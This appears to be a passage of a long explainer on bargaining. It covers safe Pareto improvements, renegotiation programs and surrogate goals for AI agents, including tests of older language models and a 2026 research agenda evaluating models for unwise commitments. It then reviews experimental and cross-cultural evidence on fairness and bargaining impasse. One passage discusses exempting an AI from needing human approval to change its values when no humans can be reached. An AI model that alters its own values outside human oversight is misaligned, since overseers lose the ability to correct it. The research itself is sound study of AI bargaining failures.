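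Many games don't contain a harmless copy of themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how players can build one with side payments. In their version of chicken, if one player dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each gets −9. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this in ordinary play, since it gets more by swerving.

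The players first choose tokens, which are moves that have no effect except through a contract. If the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the contract requires the second player to concede and the first to pay it 3, so they get (5, 3) instead of (5, 1). With similar terms for the other cases, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, and two "dare" tokens give each player −2 instead of −9. The players keep their own preferences in this version, so a clash must still harm them. The contract produces the −2 by a lottery in which both players actually dare with probability 5/12.

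A fair coin toss to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average, but a player who expects the other to swerve would refuse the toss because they expect 5 without it. That player still expects 5 in the token game, so both players can agree to play that game even if each expects the other to give way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements substantially more common in randomly generated games.

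### Renegotiation programs

The parliaments had no forecast of what their commissions would do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether parties that have forecasts and care only about their own expected payoff would also choose such improvements. In their model, each principal submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting.

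In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3), and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing. If each principal expects the other's program to yield to a stubborn opponent, both submit programs that always insist on the slot their principal prefers, and no meeting takes place.

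A renegotiation program adds a second stage to an original program like these:

1. Read the other program. If it doesn't renegotiate, follow the original program.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If that result is wasteful, propose a replacement that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If both programs propose the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the original result.

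If both programs propose slot 3 in place of a failed meeting, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. A principal loses nothing by adding the second stage, as long as other programs don't treat the principal's program worse for having one. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, the outcome stays the same, and any replacement that both programs propose is an improvement.

However, both programs must propose the same replacement. If one proposes slot 1 and the other slot 2, the original dispute returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of replacements:

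1. Each program lists the replacements it would accept, and the list may depend on the other program.
2. The programs compare their lists. If the lists have nothing in common, the original result stands.
3. If they overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks a replacement from the overlap that no other replacement there improves on for both sides.

The principals must use the same rule for the last step, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because a principal can adjust its list so that either rule leads to the same result.

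### What the programs guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party gets at least as much as in its worst Pareto-optimal outcome, which is what it would get by conceding fully to the other side. In the scheduling example, conceding fully means accepting the other side's favourite slot, which is worth 1, so each side is sure of at least 1.

Suppose the two lists don't overlap and the first assistant considers adding slot 3 to its list. Slot 3 is worth 1 to the second assistant, no more than it would get by accepting slot 1. So adding slot 3 gives the second assistant no reason to hold out against slot 1, and it lets the meeting go ahead if slot 3 is on the other list too. The same reasoning applies to the second assistant, so both include slot 3.

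This reasoning doesn't extend to better replacements. A fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 is worth 2 to each side, so both would prefer it to slot 3. But if the first assistant lists the coin toss, a counterpart that would have accepted slot 1 can strike slot 1 from its own list and get 2 instead of 1. The first assistant would then get 2 instead of 3. Each side may therefore leave out the coin toss, in which case they end up at slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in games of this kind, some beliefs always lead the parties to stop at the guaranteed minimum, even with repeated rounds of renegotiation.

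The guarantee doesn't help A and B in the $100 example. Giving either side everything is Pareto-optimal, so the guaranteed minimum for each is zero, the same as in a clash. If the only Pareto-optimal agreements were the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits and those in between, the minimum would be $61.80 for A and $33.33 for B, the same amounts as under Armstrong's rule. The guarantee helps most when conflict is worse than total surrender, as a devastating war may be.

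The proof assumes that the parties commit simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. They must also believe that nobody will punish them for adding replacements that give the other side nothing extra. If a longer list makes no difference to a party's expected payoff, the party must choose the longer list.

Some of these conditions may be hard to meet. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable code can also encourage aggression, because it makes aggressive commitments more credible. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements based on promises, such as a promise not to take certain actions, that others can tell have been broken by watching the game. DiGiovanni also thinks the program with lists needs reworking. The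 program offers the guaranteed minimum to any counterpart that renegotiates, however aggressively, so a counterpart has little to lose by asking for more.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same approach to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

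Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

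Alice has to believe that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way, and she needs a reason to switch. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the right balance may be hard to set, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is.

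Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, all now several generations old, could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. Each of the 101 scenarios paired an ordinary threat with a threat to burn the same amount of money. A successful method would make a model give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

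Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and a three-step method came close. It uses one prompt to detect a threat to burn money, a second to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, to get the decision.

The three-step method also had fewer side effects. In situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. These results show that a model can respond to both threats in nearly the same way, but the researchers wrote the threats in advance, so they didn't test whether threateners would switch to burning money.

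### Would agents choose them?

One objection, which also applies to Yudkowsky's descending lists, is that parties have more reason to demand a larger share when a clash does less harm. In the 60% example, an AI that is sure the other will demand 60% should accept 40%, because war would give it only 25% on average. If the AIs simulate the war instead, the first AI can demand 60% too and average 50%. The other AI would then also average 50%, instead of the 60% it would have received without the simulation, so it has a reason to refuse to take part.

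DiGiovanni replies that agents should satisfy participation independence, which means making the same demands they would make if the counterpart had refused to take part. The AI that would have conceded must still concede, so its counterpart loses nothing by joining. If both sides submit their programs at the same time, neither can raise its demand in response to the other's participation.

An agent might still raise its demands against everyone because it expects most counterparts to take part. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out. Researchers haven't settled whether the condition is necessary. There is a good case for it, because the higher demand could start a real conflict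 with a counterpart that stays out.

The parties must also want the same improvement. The two countries might both want to avoid war but disagree about whether a clash should end with payoffs of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). The lists of replacements only partly solve this, because they guarantee a minimum but not an efficient result. But a party loses less by giving way on the replacement than by giving up its original demand. A country that accepts (0, 2) after a clash can still get 2 whenever the other side refrains, as long as its commission still treats a clash as worth −3.

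Early commitments may rule out these improvements by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the rule might stop the AI from adopting one. He proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

The order of commitments may matter too. An agent that sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal has less reason for restraint than one that adopts the goal first, because it knows that threats will later target something it doesn't yet care about.

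Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which he calls a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. Showing that an improvement beats the default doesn't show that it beats every alternative. The parliaments' new instructions are better than telling the commissions to use their own judgement, but one parliament might do better still by ordering its commission to demand the desert no matter what.

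Renegotiation programs offer a partial answer, because they can improve on any original program. A parliament that prefers an unconditional demand can make that its original program and add renegotiation. But it must still prefer to add renegotiation, which depends on the beliefs that the proof assumes. Oesterheld suggests separating the decisions, so that an agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments.

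### The 2026 research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. It predicts that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any outside help, but warns that AIs or people could rule them out by mistake. The Center plans to study how this might happen, explain the risk to AI companies and prepare to delegate some of the research to AI systems. It also plans to test current models for several failures:

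- endorsing commitments that could rule out safe Pareto improvements
- failing to suggest such an improvement when one is clearly advisable
- misunderstanding the concept after reading a definition
- making clear errors about other parties' incentives, or being overconfident about unsettled questions
- making a high-stakes commitment without first looking into the alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so

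The planned tests start with conversations, then move to agents that negotiate through subagents, and then to more realistic simulations. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much those failures would reveal about future systems. When he wrote the agenda, it seemed to him that models reasoned poorly about these improvements even with substantial background material, though the models helped with some tasks.

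The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni (2026) followed with *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, which explains the testing process and roughly describes what should count as a clear failure. The Center is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements. It says it has very limited capacity for this work, and it scheduled a four-week course for August 2026 to bring in more researchers.

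## Laboratory and market evidence on fairness and impasse

Since the 1970s, economists have run experiments in which pairs of people bargain over something with more than one defensible way to divide it, and have counted how often they fail to agree. The failure rates range from almost zero to more than a third, depending on what the bargainers know, how much time they have, and when they learn which side they are on.

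### Equal tickets or equal money

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews an early test of Nash's axioms that Nydegger and Owen ran in 1975. Ten pairs of undergraduates sat at a table to divide a dollar, and all ten split it evenly. Ten more pairs did the same even though one player could take no more than 60 cents. That fits the Nash rule, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given the capped player 37.5 cents. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash rule gives each player 30 chips. Every pair instead gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that both earned 40 cents.

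Utility may not be proportional to money, so in their own 1979 experiment Roth and Malouf had players bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each player had their own prize, and 40 tickets gave a 40% chance of winning it. Because players either won their prize or got nothing, their utility rose in proportion to their number of tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. Players sat at separate terminals and typed messages to each other without knowing who they were bargaining with.

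In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. An even split of the tickets gives both players the same chance of winning, while giving 75 tickets to the player with the smaller prize and 25 to the other gives both the same expected winnings, about 94 cents. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick the even split, because the size of a prize only changes the units of utility. Players who knew only their own prize stayed close to the even split. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average, and the results varied much more from pair to pair. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) recount in *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* that players with the smaller prize used the messages to argue that they deserved compensation for it.

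An average of 67 might mean that each pair compromised between the two principles, or that some pairs adopted one principle and some the other. Roth and Malouf's later experiment, in which players divided chips instead of tickets, suggests that compromise was less common. In one condition, both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to one of them and 3 cents to the other. In three of the four games in that condition, 21 of the 36 pairings split the money exactly equally, one split the chips exactly equally, and nine settled in between. When players knew only the value of their own chips, most pairs divided the chips equally.

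Telling players what the other side stands to win therefore gives them a second principle to appeal to. The chips experiment did not show that this makes talks fail more often, since neither information nor unequal chip values had a significant effect on the number of failures. But only 7 of 184 games (4%) ended without a deal, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Roth and Malouf also report two lottery games from a separate study of disagreement, in which players knew only their own prizes. In the first game, one player could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither limit depended on what the other player took. All 19 pairs agreed, and 17 of them took the full 60 and 30 despite the inequality. In the second game, the players shared 90 tickets and one could have no more than 40. Four of the 19 pairs (21%) failed to agree. More disagreement in the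 second game would be expected if breakdown requires a conflict of interest, although a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tried to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew. The terms of agreement depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. Talks failed more often when the players did not have common knowledge of who knew what. One plausible reason is that a player who hears "my prize is smaller, so I should get more tickets" can't always tell whether the appeal is honest.

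### The accident lawsuit

Loewenstein, Babcock and their colleagues ran a series of experiments based on a lawsuit, which leaves far more room for interpretation than lottery tickets, with their two simple principles. The plaintiff is suing the defendant for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both subjects read the same 27 pages of testimony and have half an hour to settle. If they fail, the plaintiff receives whatever a judge awarded after reading the same material, and both sides pay legal costs. The subjects didn't know that the judge had awarded $30,560.

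Before negotiating, each subject wrote down a prediction of the award and a fair settlement amount. In the first version, from 1993, plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 higher than defendants', and their fair settlement figures averaged $17,709 higher. This is self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what is likely or fair in a way that favours oneself.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer then varied whether subjects learned their roles before or after reading the testimony. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. The two sides' judgments differed only when they knew their roles while reading. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely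 similar results.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. This explains why the order matters, since people who read the file before taking a side have less opportunity to read it selectively.

The timing experiment is good evidence that knowing one's side causes impasse, but weaker evidence that ideas of fairness do. A plaintiff who expects $45,000 from the judge has a reason to refuse $35,000 whatever they consider fair. The two sides then disagree about what the judge would award if they don't settle, which is closer to Fearon's account of war than to a clash of division rules. Two findings from 1993 suggest that fairness also matters separately. The gap between the settlements each side considered fair predicted impasse slightly better than the gap between their predictions of the judge's award,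 and raising the cost of litigation did not make settlement significantly more likely. Neither finding is strong enough to show how much of the impasse came from fairness.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce impasse. They ran the lawsuit experiment with 49 pairs of MBA students and asked the members of 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

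| | Ordinary instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Telling people about the bias changed neither their judgments nor how often they settled. They expected the other side to be biased but believed they were immune.

Besides asking for a list, the exercise's instructions warned that judges often rule less favourably than disputants expect, so some of the improvement may have come from the warning. The improvement was also measured in predictions of the award, so the exercise may have removed a disagreement about how the judge would rule without much changing ideas of fairness.

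There is evidence of the same bias in labour disputes. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had subjects negotiate under the threat of a strike that was costly to both sides. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) studied real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They asked each side which other districts were comparable with its own. The districts the unions listed had higher salaries than those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the gap between the lists was larger.

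Those unions and boards seem to have agreed that a district should pay what comparable districts pay, but they disagreed about which districts were comparable. Agreeing on a rule is not enough to settle a dispute if each side applies it to facts of its own choosing. A and B could likewise both adopt the utilitarian rule and still disagree about the exchange rate between their utilities. The field data don't show whether the choice of comparisons caused the disputes, since a bitter dispute could also lead each side to pick more extreme comparisons.

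Handing the negotiation to a representative doesn't remove self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who had 468 American law students represent one side of a simulated injury case, cite earlier findings that lawyers and law students judge fairness in their clients' favor.

### Earned claims and old losses

Bargainers often have claims from the past that can no longer be met in full, as when a government cuts promised pensions. Gächter and Riedl recreated this situation in the laboratory in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2003; journal version 2005). The players' claims exceeded the money available, so a player could appeal either to the old claims or to equality. The claims strongly influenced the bargaining, starting with the opening offers, even though they no longer gave anyone a right to the money.

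Small cues can change which principle people apply. In a 1985 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, one player in each pair had the power to choose an outcome alone, but the pair could earn more by agreeing on a different one and sharing the proceeds. When the researchers assigned this power by a game or a coin toss, 61% of the pairs shared almost equally. When they told the winner of the game that he or she had earned the power, only 32% did.

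*Bargaining under Time Pressure* reports an experiment in which players had earned different status and could appeal to an explicit reference point or to equal division. When players had less time, the average opening proposals, concessions and agreed shares hardly changed, but many more talks failed. Pairs that agreed were more likely to choose the explicit reference point and less likely to divide equally. So the distance between two opening positions poorly predicts the chance of breakdown, at least when the parties need time to move from those positions.

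An unfair earlier division can also create a dispute over principle. Dezső and colleagues had pairs of students earn money jointly by answering quiz questions. Some pairs split the first sum evenly, while in others the player with more correct answers took everything. Students then earned a new sum in pairs and bargained over it. Bargaining failed more often after a lopsided first split, but only when the same winner and loser met again. The losers wanted compensation, while the winners thought the first round had no bearing on the second. Uninvolved spectators sided with the losers, and did so to some extent even when the loser faced a winner who had profited at somebody else's expense.

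Dezső and colleagues also describe a 1993 experiment by Camerer and Loewenstein in which buyers and sellers first negotiated knowing only their own reservation prices (the worst price each would accept). Every pair reached a deal. The researchers then revealed both prices and had the same pairs negotiate the same sale again, and a significant share of the talks failed. Private information cannot easily explain these failures, because both sides now knew each other's limits. Disclosure seems to have shown some players how badly they had done the first time, and they tried to make up the loss.

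### Did they mean it?

In most of these experiments, splitting the money equally favours the player with the less valuable chips, and splitting the chips equally favours the other. We therefore can't tell from the result alone whether either player believes in the principle that favours them.

A 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues recount, comes closer to the test of making an agent switch seats. One person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours. Equal hourly pay would give the second person $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. On average, subjects who imagined having worked the 10 hours thought they should get $35.24, nearly the full hourly rate. Those who imagined having worked the 7 hours thought the other person should get an average of $30.29, about halfway between the two principles, whereas an outright opportunist would have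 chosen $25. The $4.95 difference between the two groups is self-serving, but it is smaller than the $10.71 difference between the principles.

The lawsuit experiments assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant at random, so the two groups can't have started with different principles on average. Their disagreement began with self-interest. Even so, they probably believed their predictions about the judge, because they wrote them down privately and earned a reward for accuracy. They earned no such reward for their fair-settlement figures, so it is harder to say how sincerely they gave those.

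People don't always adopt the principle of fairness that earns them the most money. Dezső and colleagues point out that Gächter and Riedl found no evidence of opportunistic ideas of fairness when people bargained over a joint product. Cappelen and colleagues likewise found in 2007 that people dividing money in a dictator game held different views of fairness but did not choose the one that benefited them most. Some disagreement about fairness therefore seems sincere, in the narrow sense that it doesn't follow from financial interest. Self-serving bias may be stronger in cases like the lawsuit, where people have a lot of case material to interpret.

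A cleaner test of disagreement about fairness would record each person's principle before assigning roles, then compare pairs who share a principle with pairs who don't. None of these experiments does this, so they show that ideas of fairness can contribute to impasse, but not how often sincere disagreement about principles would cause it on its own.

### Splitting the difference

People who disagree about principles of fairness might still reach agreement through a shared habit of making concessions. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) examined sequences of offers in seven settings: used cars, injury insurance claims, a television game show, auto rickshaw rides, housing, international trade tariffs and online retail. In all seven, people favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones. The pattern appeared at both high and low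 stakes, and Keniston and colleagues interpreted it as a strong social norm.

They also built a model of alternating offers in which neither side knows the other's limits, and proved that splitting the difference can be an equilibrium. The model has many other equilibria, so strategic reasoning alone doesn't explain why people split the difference. Their explanation is that bargainers may treat the gap between the last two offers as the gain to be shared. Halving the gap then looks fair, even if neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other.

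For A and B, the first halfway offer would again give B $35.76, but they would need to agree on when to stop. If A opens by offering B $33.33, B asks for $38.20, and each new offer splits the difference between the previous two without anyone accepting, the offers converge on $36.58, because the second opening position counts twice as much as the first. If B opened instead, they would converge on $34.95. Who opens would therefore change B's share by $1.63, a third of the original dispute, but this is a much smaller problem than an impasse that leaves both with nothing.

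Keniston and colleagues show that people favour offers that split the difference, but this doesn't mean the habit prevents many breakdowns. Their bargainers were mostly haggling over a single number, whereas two people choosing between Bach and Stravinsky have no midpoint except a lottery. People also don't always split the difference when they can. In the chips experiment, most pairs who knew both values went straight to equal money, perhaps because a principle both could recognise was easier to defend than a number halfway between two principles.

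Habit can also shape what people regard as fair. In 1993, Binmore and colleagues had groups of players practise a version of Nash's demand game against computers that steered each group towards the outcome of one of the four division rules. When the players faced one another, they began near the split they had learned and drifted to an equilibrium of the game. Afterwards, they tended to describe as fair whatever their own group had settled on. People who share a history can come to share a standard of fairness in this way, so players from different groups could sincerely disagree about what is fair.

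## How ideas of a fair split vary between societies

In Binmore's experiment, groups of players came to hold different standards of fairness after practising against different computer opponents. Societies have had much longer to develop their own standards. Economists and anthropologists have measured the differences mainly with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses it. Nearly all of these experiments pair people from the same society, so they show how much customs differ but give only indirect evidence of what happens when people with different customs bargain with each other.

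### Four cities

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran two experiments in each city, one with two-person bargaining and one with a market of many participants. The markets converged to equilibrium everywhere, with no differences between countries that affected what people earned. The bargaining results departed from the standard prediction in all four cities and differed between cities. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003; journal version 2004), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, report that offers were higher in the United States and Yugoslavia than in Japan, and lowest in Israel.

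The market served as a control. If translation, currencies or the experimenters' manner had caused the differences in bargaining, they should have affected the market too. The argument is good but not conclusive. Competition leaves traders little room to be generous, so influences that matter when two people bargain might not show up in a market.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

University students in different countries make fairly similar offers. The most common offer is almost always half, and the average is usually between 40% and 45%. But in 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the most common offer among the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, was 15%, and that they almost never refused an offer.

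To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, twelve field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They published a short account in 2001 and a full one in Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. The 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages in most places. Average offers ranged from 25% of the stake among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

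| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | real offers not tested | real offers not tested |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
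| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

A society's average offer does not reliably predict how often deals fail, because responders who expect low offers tend to accept them. Hadza proposers in the smaller camps offered 27% on average, almost the same as the Machiguenga, but Hadza responders in those camps refused 8 of 29 offers, while Machiguenga responders refused 1 of 21.

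The Hadza seem to lack this kind of agreement even among themselves. They share meat widely, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait outside camp until nightfall to sneak meat into their shelters. At Lamalera, by contrast, a designated person divides each whale into shares fixed in advance. Henrich and colleagues suggest that dividing the money in the experiment there may have felt like dividing a whale, because the sum was worth ten days' wages.

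The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it, so a single minimum acceptable share doesn't describe how they respond. In their villages, accepting a large gift creates a strong obligation to repay, perhaps at a time or in a form that doesn't suit the receiver, and people often turn such gifts down. A proposer who offered 60% to be safe could therefore be refused for being too generous.

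People in three of the societies also played the dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse the offer. Average offers fell from 44% to 31% among the Orma herders of Kenya, from 33% to 20% among the Hadza, and from 37% to 32% among the Tsimane. Most of what proposers offered therefore didn't depend on the threat of refusal. Few or none of them gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

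Some of the samples are tiny. Kazakh herders refused none of ten offers, but if their true refusal rate were 24%, the same as the Hadza's, ten acceptances in a row would happen about one time in sixteen. The Tsimane accepted all 70 offers, which would almost never happen at that rate, so the evidence that they rarely refuse is much stronger.

### Markets, shared work and religion

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on two scales. One measured how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating outside the immediate family. The other combined involvement in markets with the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. Together, the scales accounted for 47% of the variation between societies in average offers. Offers were higher where people cooperated more outside the family and where they were more involved in markets.

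The researchers produced most of these rankings by standing in line and swapping places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order. This procedure is subjective, although an outside expert who hadn't seen the results ranked political complexity almost the same way. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a custom of fair dealing could help markets grow.

Differences within societies give the market explanation little support. In six of the seven societies with data on wage work, people who worked for wages made about the same ultimatum offers as people who didn't. Offers differed between Tsimane villages, but distance from the nearest market town didn't explain the differences. Markets might still shape customs that everyone in a society follows, whether or not they trade much.

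Henrich and a larger team published a second round of experiments in 2010, covering fifteen populations and using a better measure of market involvement, the percentage of calories that people bought. As before, populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers. Members of a world religion (Christianity or Islam) also tended to offer more, though not on every measure. The team added a game in which a bystander could pay to punish an ungenerous dictator, and found that larger communities punished unfairness more.

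These findings, like those from the first round, are correlations. If they reflect lasting customs, the riskiest match would be between a proposer from a small community with little trade and a responder from a large one, because the proposer is used to low offers and the responder is used to punishing them.

### How much of the difference is culture?

Differences between societies look less dramatic in a wider comparison by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which combined 75 ultimatum game results from 37 papers covering 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40% of the sum and responders refused 16% of offers. Offers did not differ significantly between regions, but refusal rates did. Asian responders refused more often than Americans, and responders in the western United States refused less often than those in the east.

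But the regions were very broad. South America included both Peru, where the Machiguenga had offered 26%, and Paraguay, where the Aché had offered 48%, so large differences within a region could cancel out. Asia included Japan, Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, whose Au and Gnau peoples may account for some of the region's high refusal rate. The lack of a regional difference in offers therefore doesn't contradict the differences between small societies.

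Oosterbeek and colleagues also tested whether countries' cultural and economic traits predict behaviour, and found that only respect for authority did. Proposers offered less in countries with more respect for authority, but responders there were no more willing to accept a given offer. Individualism, acceptance of unequal power, trust, attitudes to competition, national income and income inequality did not predict behaviour.

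They also objected to comparisons between countries because most studies sample one city in each. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in Pittsburgh than in Tokyo. A later study by Buchan and colleagues compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo and found higher offers in Tokyo, which suggests that samples from the same place can differ as much as cultures are supposed to.

The objection that the stakes were too low is weaker. Across the 75 results, going from the smallest sum to the largest lowered the average offer by less than 6 percentage points. The largest sum was worth more than a sixth of a country's annual income per person. Larger sums make responders more willing to accept, so small experiments may exaggerate how often deals would fail when more is at stake. But some Americans still refused 20% of $400.

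Changes in procedure can have larger effects. When experimenters asked responders to commit to a minimum before seeing the offer, the refusal rate rose by about 13 percentage points, nearly as much as the average refusal rate. Johnson and Mislin found in *Cultures of Kindness* that changes in procedure explained about 40% of the variation in trust in a related game, where one player entrusts money to another.

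Researchers didn't present the game in the same way in every small society either. One explained it to the Aché by comparing it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, and another invited players by calling the kind of gathering that the Achuar and Quichua hold for communal work. Both choices could have affected how people played. But Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and their average offers were 26%, 34% and 48%. Cultural differences therefore remain when the procedure is the same, though the exact gap between any two societies is doubtful.

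### Which inequalities people accept

Offers in the ultimatum game show how much people will give up, but not why they think a division is fair. In another group of experiments, people divide money between others. They have nothing to gain, so self-serving bias, which complicates the lawsuit experiments, can't easily explain their disagreements.

Suppose two workers do the same job and a lottery gives one of them a $100 bonus. An egalitarian would share the money equally. So would a meritocrat, who thinks people should keep what they earn but not what they get by luck. A libertarian, in the sense these researchers use, would leave the money with the winner. If the bonus instead goes to the more productive worker, the meritocrat would agree with the libertarian that the worker should keep it. Two people can therefore agree on how to divide $100 in one case and disagree on how to divide the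 same amount in another.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden gave Americans and Norwegians the same real decisions about whether to reduce an inequality, and told them whether luck or work had produced it and what reducing it would cost. The two nationalities differed significantly in their views of fairness, but not in how much weight they gave to efficiency. Because everyone had this information, different beliefs about the facts are less likely to explain the disagreement.

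Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Fairness Across the World* to test more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which contain 80% of the world's population (AlphaGalileo, *Luck or merit*). A journal published the study in September 2026. On average, people were more willing to accept inequality that came from work than inequality that came from chance, and the source of the inequality mattered much more to them than the cost of redistribution.

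Countries differed mostly in how people viewed gains from luck. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but *Fairness Across the World* also found substantial support for the other two views in many countries. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing gains from luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay* puts Norway and China at opposite ends of the range.

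A Norwegian firm and a Chinese firm that shared a windfall might thus disagree about whether the one that happened to find it should keep more. Their disagreement could be sincere, since people in the two countries gave different answers when they were dividing strangers' money and had none of their own at stake. But people who would prefer another division may still accept the one on offer when refusing it would mean losing the deal, and the experiments don't measure how often they would.

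### Differences within societies

A person's society is only a rough guide to what they will offer. In the fifteen small-scale societies, group membership explained about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was between members of the same group. Few individual traits predicted behaviour either, and age, sex, schooling and wealth made no consistent difference.

The right size of group to study is uncertain, because behavior also varies within a society. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average, compared with 27% in the smaller camps, although people move freely between camps. Among the Sangu of Tanzania, farmers refused 5 of 20 offers and herders refused 1 of 20, although a person may be a farmer at one time of life and a herder at another. These people seem to adjust to local expectations rather than carry one fixed standard. If so, they might also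 adjust to a stranger's custom after dealing with strangers often enough.

In large countries, views of what is fair can differ by class as they do by nationality. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country, just as richer countries are more meritocratic than poorer ones. Bechert and Osberg (2026) also emphasise in *Great Plains, Few Peaks* that beliefs about fair pay differ within countries as well as between them. Two negotiators from the same country may therefore disagree more about what is fair than two from different countries.

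### When members of different societies bargain

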